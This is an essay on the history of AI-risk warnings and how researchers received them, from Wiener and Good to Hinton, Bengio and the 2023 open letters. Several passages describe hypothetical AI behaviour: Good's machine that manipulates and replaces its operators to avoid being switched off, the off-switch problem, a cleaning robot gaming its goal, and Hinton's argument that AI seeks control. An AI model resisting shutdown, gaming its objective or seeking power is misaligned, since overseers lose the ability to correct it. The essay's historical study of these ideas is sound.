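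Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War he developed a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017). In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed *A Scientist Rebels*, his reply to a researcher at an aircraft company who wanted a copy of Wiener's wartime paper on missiles. Wiener (1947) refused to send it. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that if scientists spread information about a weapon, somebody will almost certainly use that weapon. He knew the company could get the paper from the government anyway, but he used the request to announce that he did not expect to publish anything more that "irresponsible militarists" could misuse.

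Wiener also made national news by cancelling a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for the event. Strand reports in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that many scientists admired his stand, but that it disturbed people who thought knowledge belonged to everyone. Missile research continued without him. In 1948 he complained that scientists were losing their independence even faster than he had expected.

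Wiener (1960) warned about the machines themselves in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May. He discussed a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by reviewing past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the man who had programmed it. He argued that such machines could work so fast that people might not understand what they were doing until it was too late to intervene. People might also give a machine a goal they had not thought through. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games could win on points while destroying the country it was defending. If people can't interfere once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

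Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will turn malicious, but it does not address the bottle factory, which has no will and ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do.

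Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later, when he drafted comments for an edition of Wiener's collected works. Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writing as showing an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and thought Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. Robert Fano, a computer scientist at MIT, was milder. In an article printed with *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 magazine interview with Wiener, he compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands.

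Wiener's eminence as a mathematician was never in doubt, but it gave him little influence over the people building AI. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, later wrote that he had chosen it partly to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The most worrying machine Wiener could point to was one that played checkers. He also gave researchers little to do. He urged them to use their imagination and keep re-examining their aims, but he did not propose an experiment or a theorem to prove.

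### Good and Weizenbaum

Like Wiener, Alan Turing raised the possibility, saying in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, explained how it might happen. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) considered a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in full in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, 2023).

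Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he was also thinking about the dangers. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes him writing in 1970 that somebody should start an association to consider the implications, and that he hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also explained why switching off the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. AI researchers mostly ignored these warnings. According to the New Statesman (2023), by 1998 Good suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. He wrote this in an autobiographical note, where it could have little effect on the field.

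Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT drew a much stronger response. In 1966 he released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, often by turning the user's remarks into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some of his colleagues imagined cheap automated therapy for everyone. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can, and he accused other AI researchers of serving the military.

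McCarthy, by then head of Stanford's AI laboratory, circulated a hostile draft review in which he traced the book's positions to "new left" politics. He also told readers that a struggle over jobs at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, called such tactics "simply indecent". He wrote that a computer's intelligence would always be alien in some human matters, because a computer does not grow up as a person does, but he denied having set any limit on how intelligent it could become. Within days McCarthy wrote *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976).

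Weizenbaum told a reporter in 1977 that he was a heretic. He kept his professorship until he retired in 1988, and later moved back to Germany, which he had fled as a boy and where an institute now bears his name. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* describes him as lonely among his colleagues and still obscure in the industry he criticised, though artists and critics of technology admire him. His warning was hard for AI researchers to take up because he was asking them to give up projects and distrust the Defense Department, which paid for much of their work. His harsh tone made it easier for them to argue about his manners and politics instead. He was worried about what computers would do to people's idea of themselves, so even a sympathetic reader would not have learned from him how to make a powerful machine safe.

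### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the panel's 25 members, well-known AI researchers including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the organisers chose partly because of the biologists' 1975 meeting there.

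According to the Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*, Paul Berg, who had organised that meeting, said scientists should engage the public early, before the two sides become entrenched as they had over genetically modified food. But the AI researchers saw no emergency. Biologists in 1975 had just stopped their own experiments because the technique was advancing so quickly, whereas the AI researchers were openly disappointed by their field's slow progress.

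*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The panel still wanted more research on verifying what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel, later recalled in the slides for *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and felt too alarmist.

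One lasting result was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz arranged at Stanford in 2014 and which produces a report every five years. In his framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among many topics and asked what research might make it less likely. He also asked whether public anxiety might slow or shut down valuable research. He expected that delays in deploying useful AI would continue to do more harm than the dangers some people had raised.

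### Russell's campaign

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was harder to treat as an outsider because he and Peter Norvig wrote the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its first edition, in 1995, already had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop on the subject and came away thinking most of his colleagues were not interested. He began to speak out in 2013, including on a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings.

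In February 2014 Russell told GiveWell, a charity evaluator investigating AI's effects on society, what stood in the way of work on AI risk. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records several obstacles. People associated the danger with science fiction and with a fringe of the field that usually lacked technical credentials. AI researchers believed deeply in the benefits of their work, so some heard any talk of risk as an attack by people who feared technology. Studying distant dangers also took time away from current projects.

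Russell thought the main obstacle was that researchers had no technical framework for studying the problem. He suggested bringing about a dozen of them together for a week or two. It might then take a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results. After that, government science agencies might pay for a full programme, but he thought they were unlikely to do so earlier. Wiener, Good and Weizenbaum had no such plan.

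Two months later Russell published an article with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. Its short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on whether it could be controlled at all. They tied the article to a Hollywood film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, which may have made their warning easier to dismiss as science fiction. The headline in *The Independent* named only Hawking. This fits Merton's observation that the most famous scientist tends to get most of the credit, though it was odd here because Russell was the only author who worked on AI.

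Public attention grew quickly in 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July, with praise from Bill Gates on the cover, and in October Elon Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon". None of the three was an AI researcher, so their fame could draw attention to the danger but gave AI researchers little reason to think it was real.

Russell wanted the field to change its aim, from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, but he did not ask anyone to stop work. In December 2014 he called regulation of basic research misguided, according to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which he advised. He pointed out that in nuclear fusion research, containment is part of the job. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of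 AI* (Krakovna, 2015) quotes the announcement of a 2015 lecture, in which he called this change of aim a "fundamental reorientation of the field".

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter. The signatories called for more research to make AI robust and beneficial, and attached a list of research topics. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known researchers in deep learning. The letter was easy to sign because it did not mention extinction, and because researchers seldom oppose a call for more research funding. The signatures are therefore very weak evidence of how worried these researchers were.

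Musk gave the institute $10 million the same month. That July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, out of roughly 300 applications. Russell had expected governments to fund the work once researchers had a framework, but Musk funded it before they had one. In 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell.

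One of the centre's early papers, on the off switch that Good had worried about in 1970, gives an idea of what a technical framework could look like. Suppose designers give a machine a goal and assign a value to being switched off. If that value is too low, the machine has a reason to resist. If it is too high, the machine has a reason to behave badly so that someone presses the switch. Burden and colleagues describe this result, by Nate Soares and others, as showing that no value is satisfactory.

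In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose, in an invented example, that the machine assigns a 60% chance to an action being worth +10 to its user and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. If the machine simply acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the user decide whether to switch it off, the user will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if *U* is the action's value to the user, E[max(*U*, 0)] is never less than max(E[*U*], 0), so the machine never does worse by letting the user decide.

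The advantage disappears if the machine is certain about *U* and shrinks if the user often makes mistakes. Nobody could build this result into a real system in 2017, but other researchers could check, criticise and extend it, which they could not easily do with Wiener's story about the bottle factory.

### Colleagues who were not persuaded

Ng said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison holds only if there will be plenty of time to deal with the problem once it is visible. Russell later replied that the field was in effect planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. They were arguing about whether the world had enough time to find a solution, and neither had good evidence of how much time there was or how long a solution would take.

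Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in 2016 that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. He cited his survey of AAAI fellows, most of whom thought it was more than 25 years away. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had never asked whether it was dangerous. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as unconcerned even though he was one of the best-known researchers worried about the risk. Etzioni also apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Russell and Dafoe had the stronger argument, since a danger can be both distant and serious. But the American government's position was closer to Etzioni's, and a White House report that October concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent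 AI should have little effect on current policy.

The best account of how deep learning researchers reacted comes from David Krueger, who was a graduate student at Bengio's institute in Montreal in those years and later became a professor. In recollections published in 2026, he says he had expected Russell's advocacy to settle whether serious people were worried. Instead, the people around him dismissed Russell as a "good old-fashioned AI" researcher, from the time before machine learning took over the field. The label was inaccurate, since Russell had published on machine learning, including a well-known paper with Ng in 2000.

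Deep learning became the leading approach to AI after a neural network built by Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Krueger recalls that journalists then asked Hinton, Bengio and LeCun about the danger, and that all three played it down. Their approach was finally working after years of being unfashionable, so it was an awkward time to ask whether its success might be bad. Hinton may have been less dismissive than Krueger remembers. In 2015 *The New Yorker* quoted him as saying that he carried on because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", echoing Oppenheimer's remark about the hydrogen bomb. Bengio soon accepted that it was reasonable for a few people to study the problem, though he thought other things were more pressing. He changed his mind much more thoroughly in 2023.

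Krueger is one witness, writing about ten years later, and he has campaigned on the danger himself. But his account fits Hollander's theory that people earn status by being good at what their group does. After 2012 the group's work shifted to deep learning. Russell's textbook still impressed journalists, funders and most of the older field, but young deep learning researchers looked to the people whose methods they used. So a researcher's standing in one subfield may not carry over to another, even when outsiders can't tell the two apart. A warning from Hinton or Bengio in 2015 would probably have counted for more with these researchers than anything Russell could say.

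### How safety became respectable

Krueger remembers the mood improving in about 2016. Other researchers stopped mocking him and began to treat safety like any other speciality. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they politely said that was cool and described their own work. By 2022 alignment was a major research topic. Endorsements from eminent people and concrete research problems that others could take up may have brought about this change, but Krueger gives most of the credit to large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, because they made alignment commercially useful.

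The best-known list of research problems was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016. They used the example of a cleaning robot and set out five difficulties:

- how to stop it from causing side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is quicker than going round it;
- how to stop it from gaming its goal, for instance by covering up a mess instead of cleaning it;
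- how to supervise it when checking everything it does would take too long;
- how to let it experiment without trying something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket;
- how to make it cope when it moves from an office to a factory, where its old habits may be dangerous.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is mainly about accidents and contains little about superintelligence, so a researcher could work on any of its five problems without believing that AI might end the world. None of the six researchers who wrote it was famous at the time. One of them, Jacob Steinhardt, had taken part two years earlier in GiveWell's interview with Russell, who said then that the field lacked a framework. Another, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

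This work led to a method for training systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a second program, called a reward model, to give each clip a score *r*. They modelled the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), so a clip that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. They then trained the robot to get high scores. After about 900 comparisons it had learned to do a backflip, though nobody had written a formula for one.

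This work stayed a speciality until companies needed it to make language models more useful. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which could do many tasks but often took skill to use, because it had been trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. OpenAI then applied the 2017 method to it, with people ranking written answers instead of clips. In early 2022 the company reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though the new model was more than 100 times smaller. Any company selling a language model now had a commercial reason to care about alignment, even if its staff weren't worried about extinction.

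The timing mostly supports Krueger. If endorsements had been the main cause, interest should have surged soon after 2014 and 2015, when famous people spoke out and the grants arrived. Krueger says it grew slowly for several years, then rapidly from 2020. Even then, professors still told students that alignment was a waste of time, as an earlier generation had said of deep learning. Selman gives similar evidence for the earlier, smaller shift in opinion between 2009 and about 2014. He lists several reasons why many researchers had begun to take advanced AI more seriously, chiefly that machines had begun to see and hear. Burden and colleagues credit both Bostrom's book and deep learning with attracting talent and money, but do not try to separate their effects.

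Krueger's explanation leaves out where the method came from. Christiano and Amodei were working on it years before it had an obvious market, because they were worried about safety. OpenAI, where they developed it, began in 2015 with Musk's backing, partly out of the same fears. The warnings of 2014 and 2015 therefore probably helped to pay for a small group of researchers and give them somewhere to work, and commercial demand later spread their method. Companies would have needed a way to make language models follow instructions anyway, and might have found one without these researchers, perhaps a year or two later.

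It was also a narrower change than Russell had asked for. He wanted provable guarantees, whereas a reward model only imitates the judgements of the people who trained it, including their mistakes. Krueger, who had done early work on reward models, thought that such methods did little to make AI trustworthy and feared that they would make it useful enough to sell widely before it was safe. Most newcomers accepted that there was an alignment problem but did not consider it a threat to human existence.

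Some researchers did begin to worry about extinction. Krueger found that from 2021, and more so in 2022, professors with at least as much experience as he had were asking him what they should do. They were alarmed by how well the new models worked, so their worry too looks like a response to the technology more than to anyone's reputation.

But they tended to raise the subject cautiously, dropping hints to see how he would react. He says safety researchers had to leave extinction out to be accepted in the field, and the taboo on mentioning it survived even after alignment became popular. The taboo was not absolute, since in 2017 more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed a set of 23 principles, one of which mentioned existential risks. But signing a long list alongside many others is much easier than telling a colleague that your shared work might kill everyone. In 2022 many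 researchers who privately feared this were still waiting for others to say so first, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

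## Hinton and Bengio change their minds in public, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million users. In March 2023 the company released a stronger model, GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both assumed that machines as capable as people were decades away, but that winter and spring each decided he had been wrong and said so publicly.

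### The request for a six-month pause

Bengio acted first, by signing the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers. If the companies did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that developers followed them.

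Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, and the number of signatures later passed 31,000. The signers had different concerns. According to Brownell's *Doom, Inc* (2023), Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, signed because he worried about job losses and companies taking people's data. He thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science.

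No company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected a pause, according to an Associated Press report on Cheddar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not promise to wait. Musk started an AI company, xAI, the same year. On the letter's first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the pause had not happened, though it saw a great deal of progress in other ways.

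In 1974, Paul Berg and his colleagues promised to stop their own experiments. The people who signed the 2023 letter were asking others to give up a lead in a market where Microsoft had just invested $10 billion. Few of the signers worked at the leading AI companies, and Bengio ran a university institute that could not have trained a rival to GPT-4.

### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton did not sign the letter. He called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said China would carry on if the United States stopped, according to Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. He wanted companies to keep developing AI but to put comparable resources into making it safe.

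On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Hinton, then 75, had left Google after ten years. In a Twitter post quoted by WHDH, he wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which had "acted very responsibly". According to Fast Company Middle East, he also said that people would find his praise of Google more credible once the company had stopped paying him.

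Hinton changed his mind while trying to make AI use less energy, as Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* explains. A brain runs on about 12 watts, whereas ChatGPT, by one estimate, used a gigawatt-hour of electricity a day. Hinton designed a network that learned more as a brain does, which used less power but worked less well. He realised he had overlooked that thousands of copies of a digital network can each study different data, then pool what they have learned by exchanging the numbers that make up the network. People can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking or writing. After believing for about 50 years that the brain was the better design, Hinton now thought AI might overtake it in five to 20 years.

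Hinton argued that AI systems could seek control without being hostile, because people will give them goals and let them choose the steps, and gaining more control helps with almost any goal. He had no remedy, and said he wished the problem were like climate change, where people at least know they should stop burning carbon.

Within days, Musk and the White House had asked for Hinton's advice, according to *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023). In the following months he received more than a thousand interview requests. The people who had urged him to speak up included Roger Grosse, a much less famous colleague at the University of Toronto who also worked for Anthropic.

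### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

CNN (2023) reported that David Krueger had first proposed the statement. Krueger, the former student at Bengio's institute who remembered colleagues dismissing Russell, was by then a professor at Cambridge. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said many people were worried in private and that the statement was a "coming-out" for some of them.

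According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, the organisers first showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton. It then went round the major AI companies, where some employees signed. The Future of Life Institute helped by writing to people who had signed its March letter. Brena received an email with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", referring to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He felt that something was off this time and did not sign.

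More than 350 people had signed the statement by the first day, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that staff confirmed each signature by email or in person, which mattered because false names had appeared on the March letter. It also describes Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists in the world.

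The organisers first recruited prominent people who were willing to sign before many others had (those with low thresholds, in Granovetter's terms), then used their names to reach everybody else. This is a good way to break a taboo. David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety at Toronto, had worried two years earlier that the subject would hurt his career and his students' job prospects, and he was heartened when thousands of researchers signed open letters in 2023. But the method makes the signatures weaker evidence of danger, because many people signed knowing that Hinton had. The organisers also had no reason to approach likely opponents, so the list doesn't show how many would have refused.

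The signatories did not ask for anything specific that anyone could carry out or refuse, so the heads of AI companies could sign the one-sentence statement in May without changing what they did afterward. Hendrycks said that a menu of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message. One signatory told Fast Company that the sentence "sounds true" even to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control.

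### Bengio explains himself

Bengio gave a fuller account of his reasons in essays on his website that summer. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes how he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019. He followed the argument about losing control of AI but did not take in what it meant for his own career. He still thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that society would benefit greatly before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for machines so unlike the existing ones.

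When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language, and GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning. As far as he could tell, the improvement came mostly from more computing power and data. For over two years he had been working on a way to give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked. He thought that if that or a similar project succeeded, little might remain to be done to reach human-level AI. He now put human-level AI five to 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

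Bengio also explains in the essay why it is hard to change one's mind on such a question. Researchers want to believe that their work does good, he writes, so they tend to brush aside the thought that it might do great harm, or to look for reassuring arguments. Bengio, who had a 20-month-old grandson, found it painful to question the value of his own work, and on some days wished he could stop thinking about it. But he denied having said that he felt "lost" over his life's work, a statement that a BBC headline had attributed to him.

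Bengio describes strong disagreement among otherwise rational people who share the same values, made worse by social media, but he does not name colleagues who turned against him. He asks both sides, himself included, to consider their own biases. He does not treat his opponents' psychology as proof that they are wrong, nor could he, since a critic could just as easily say that a researcher near the end of a career is drawn to the idea of having created something that might change history. He also recalls that Szilard and Fermi disagreed in 1939 over a chain reaction that Fermi thought was about 10% likely. Fermi thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions.

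In another essay, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks the danger into four questions, all assuming that governments pass no relevant new rules:

- *A*: within ten years, will people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford?
- *B*: if so, will somebody deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic?
- *C*: if so, will somebody give one instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned?
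- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, will existing defences protect people?

The approximate risk is then *P*(*A*) × [1 − (1 − *P*(*B*))(1 − *P*(*C*))] × (1 − *P*(*D*)). In an invented example, someone answers 50%, 60%, 50% and 80%. The middle term is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8%. Someone who gives the same first three answers but trusts the defences at 99% gets 0.4%. Bengio notes that answering well requires expertise in several fields besides AI.

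In October 2023, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts asked companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, VentureBeat reported. They also asked governments to register large AI systems and protect whistleblowers. No leading company announced that it would spend a third. OpenAI had come closest in July, when it promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team under Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's. It closed the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and his co-leader had left.

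### Why people listened to these two

Young deep learning researchers could not dismiss Hinton and Bengio as they had dismissed Russell, because they used the two men's methods every day.

Hinton and Bengio had also changed sides. Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life that this is rare and makes people take notice, and he called Hinton's warning a "thunderclap". Earlier systems had not alarmed either man, so their alarm in 2023 suggested that the new ones were different. A habitual worrier would have warned that year whatever ChatGPT could do. But they did not change their minds independently, since both were reacting to the same products and Bengio's essays draw on Hinton's argument about digital networks. Their expertise also bears mainly on the first of Bengio's four questions, and much less on what people would do with such machines or how well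 society could defend itself.

Hinton and Bengio lost less by warning publicly about AI than the headlines suggested. In an interview on the history of AI at Edinburgh (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), Hinton said he had left Google "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn. He had also given age as part of the reason in May 2023, as Brown reported for MIT's business school. Speakers' agencies soon offered him paid engagements, and he tried the one with the highest fee, in Las Vegas. Bengio kept his professorship and his institute.

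Hinton and Bengio still had reputations to lose. Hinton told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. Aaron Brindle, who had handled Hinton's press relations at Google, warned him that talk of the end of the world might overshadow everything else he had done. Hinton replied that the best thing to do with a good reputation is to "squander it", since nobody can keep it after death.

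### LeCun, Ng and other doubters

Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", Taylor (2023) reported that June in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He argued mainly that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines, because they confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In his view, humans have that urge because they evolved as social animals competing for rank, while a machine would want power only if somebody built that desire into it, and he saw no reason to do so.

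He also opposed slowing research. He said governments should regulate products, but that holding back research would only reduce the knowledge that could make AI safer (quoted in Fortune, 2023). By the autumn he was accusing some technology leaders of a superiority complex for thinking that they could be trusted with powerful AI and the public could not. He did not think superhuman AI was close.

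LeCun's argument counters the idea that machines will resent people or crave status, but it is weaker against Hinton, who had not assumed that machines would inherit any urges. The machine Hinton described would seek control because control would help it finish the job its owner gave it. LeCun could answer that designers will limit what a machine may do along the way, and the dispute would then be about how reliable those limits are. In terms of Bengio's questions, LeCun gave low answers to *A* and *C*. Neither side had an experiment in 2023 that could settle the matter.

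A week after the extinction statement, Andrew Ng wrote in a newsletter titled *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He did see risks such as bias, inaccurate answers, lost jobs and concentrated power, but also benefits such as lives saved by better health care and safer cars. He cited Chris Manning of Stanford, who thought that a large, quiet majority of AI researchers did not share the fears of a loud minority. Ng added that new technologies had often caused panic before, and that attention to imaginary dangers left regulators less time for privacy and monopoly.

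Ng had a fair complaint about the statement, which at 22 words was too short to explain how extinction would happen. Out of respect for Hinton and Bengio, he promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who were worried. By October he was more hostile, and told an Australian newspaper that large technology companies were lying about the risks to bring in rules that would hurt competitors. Ng, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio remained friends. Ng and LeCun both posted photographs of themselves with Hinton, and LeCun added that people can disagree about important things and still be good friends.

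Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), was harsher. He had refused Bengio's request to sign the March letter. He told Brownell that he had read books by leading people who warn of the danger and found no argument in them, only people using "all the levers to generate fear". He was "extremely disappointed" in both Hinton and Bengio. Andrew Barto, Sutton's co-author on the standard reinforcement learning textbook, signed the extinction statement.

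Nick Frosst, Hinton's first employee at Google's Toronto laboratory, disagreed with him because of what he saw at work at Cohere, which he had co-founded and which sells language models. Frosst thought such models merely predict the next word and could not "go rogue". Hinton replied that calling a model a collection of scraps from the internet is like calling a person a collection of the animals they have eaten. He joked that he would go with "the supermajority" when Toronto Life's reporter asked which of the three Turing Award winners to believe.

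### Gebru, Mitchell and present harms

Other critics had warned about language models before ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's team on AI ethics. In 2020 they and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, asked in a paper whether such models could be too big and whether they made prejudice worse. Google asked Gebru to withdraw it, according to Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher*. AI News (2021) reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, said she had shared it only a day before the deadline, though internal review takes two weeks.

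Gebru then sent colleagues an email criticising Google's slow progress in hiring women. She said the company fired her, while Google said she had resigned. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of breaking its code of conduct and removing confidential files, according to ZDNET's *Google fires top ethical AI expert Margaret Mitchell*.

Two days after Hinton's announcement, Mitchell said she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports her objection that he was worrying about something further off and skipping over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornographic images of women, which were already hurting people. Bender called talk of doom a distraction from surveillance, data theft and the exploitation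 of workers. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought much of the talk of extinction was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis".

These critics could point to actual victims, while Hinton's case rested on an argument about the future. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once. Bengio, who had worked on discrimination by AI for years, thought the same kinds of rules, such as audits and reporting requirements, would help with both. That is a good argument about laws, but ministers and journalists have limited time, and neither side had measured whether attention to one worry reduced attention to the other. Hinton said in a television interview that Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than his. This did not explain his silence in 2020, when someone of his standing could have supported her at little risk to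 himself and might have protected her.

A magazine of the IET, a British engineering institution, remarked that Hinton's exit was "not a Timnit Gebru/Margaret Mitchell re-run". Hinton was at the end of his career and praised Google, while Gebru and Mitchell were in mid-career and had criticised its research and treatment of staff while working there. He is also a white man and Gebru is a Black woman, and few people outside the field had used a language model in 2020, when Gebru left Google. All these differences favoured Hinton, so the comparison cannot show how much his professional standing mattered by itself. The press covered Gebru's case widely, and her paper is the first work cited in the notes to the pause letter. She and her co-authors publicly accused the letter's organisers of stoking fears about imaginary future machines.

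### What governments did

Hinton soon had access to several governments. He talked to a vice-president of the European Commission and several American senators or their staff. In July the White House told him about voluntary safety promises by AI companies, and he says it did so before telling Congress. At Downing Street he advised a dozen of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's aides to consider a universal basic income, because he expected AI to destroy so many jobs, but Britain did not introduce one.

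Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau took Hinton to dinner, and they talked for two and a half hours. In September 2023 the government published a voluntary code for companies that develop or use AI, including promises to manage risks, publish information about their systems and keep humans in charge. Toronto Life says the dinner partly informed the code. But in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the government had already introduced a bill to regulate AI, and it meant the code to fill the gap until the bill passed. The bill lapsed when Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025. Hinton may have influenced the wording or timing of a policy that was already on its way.

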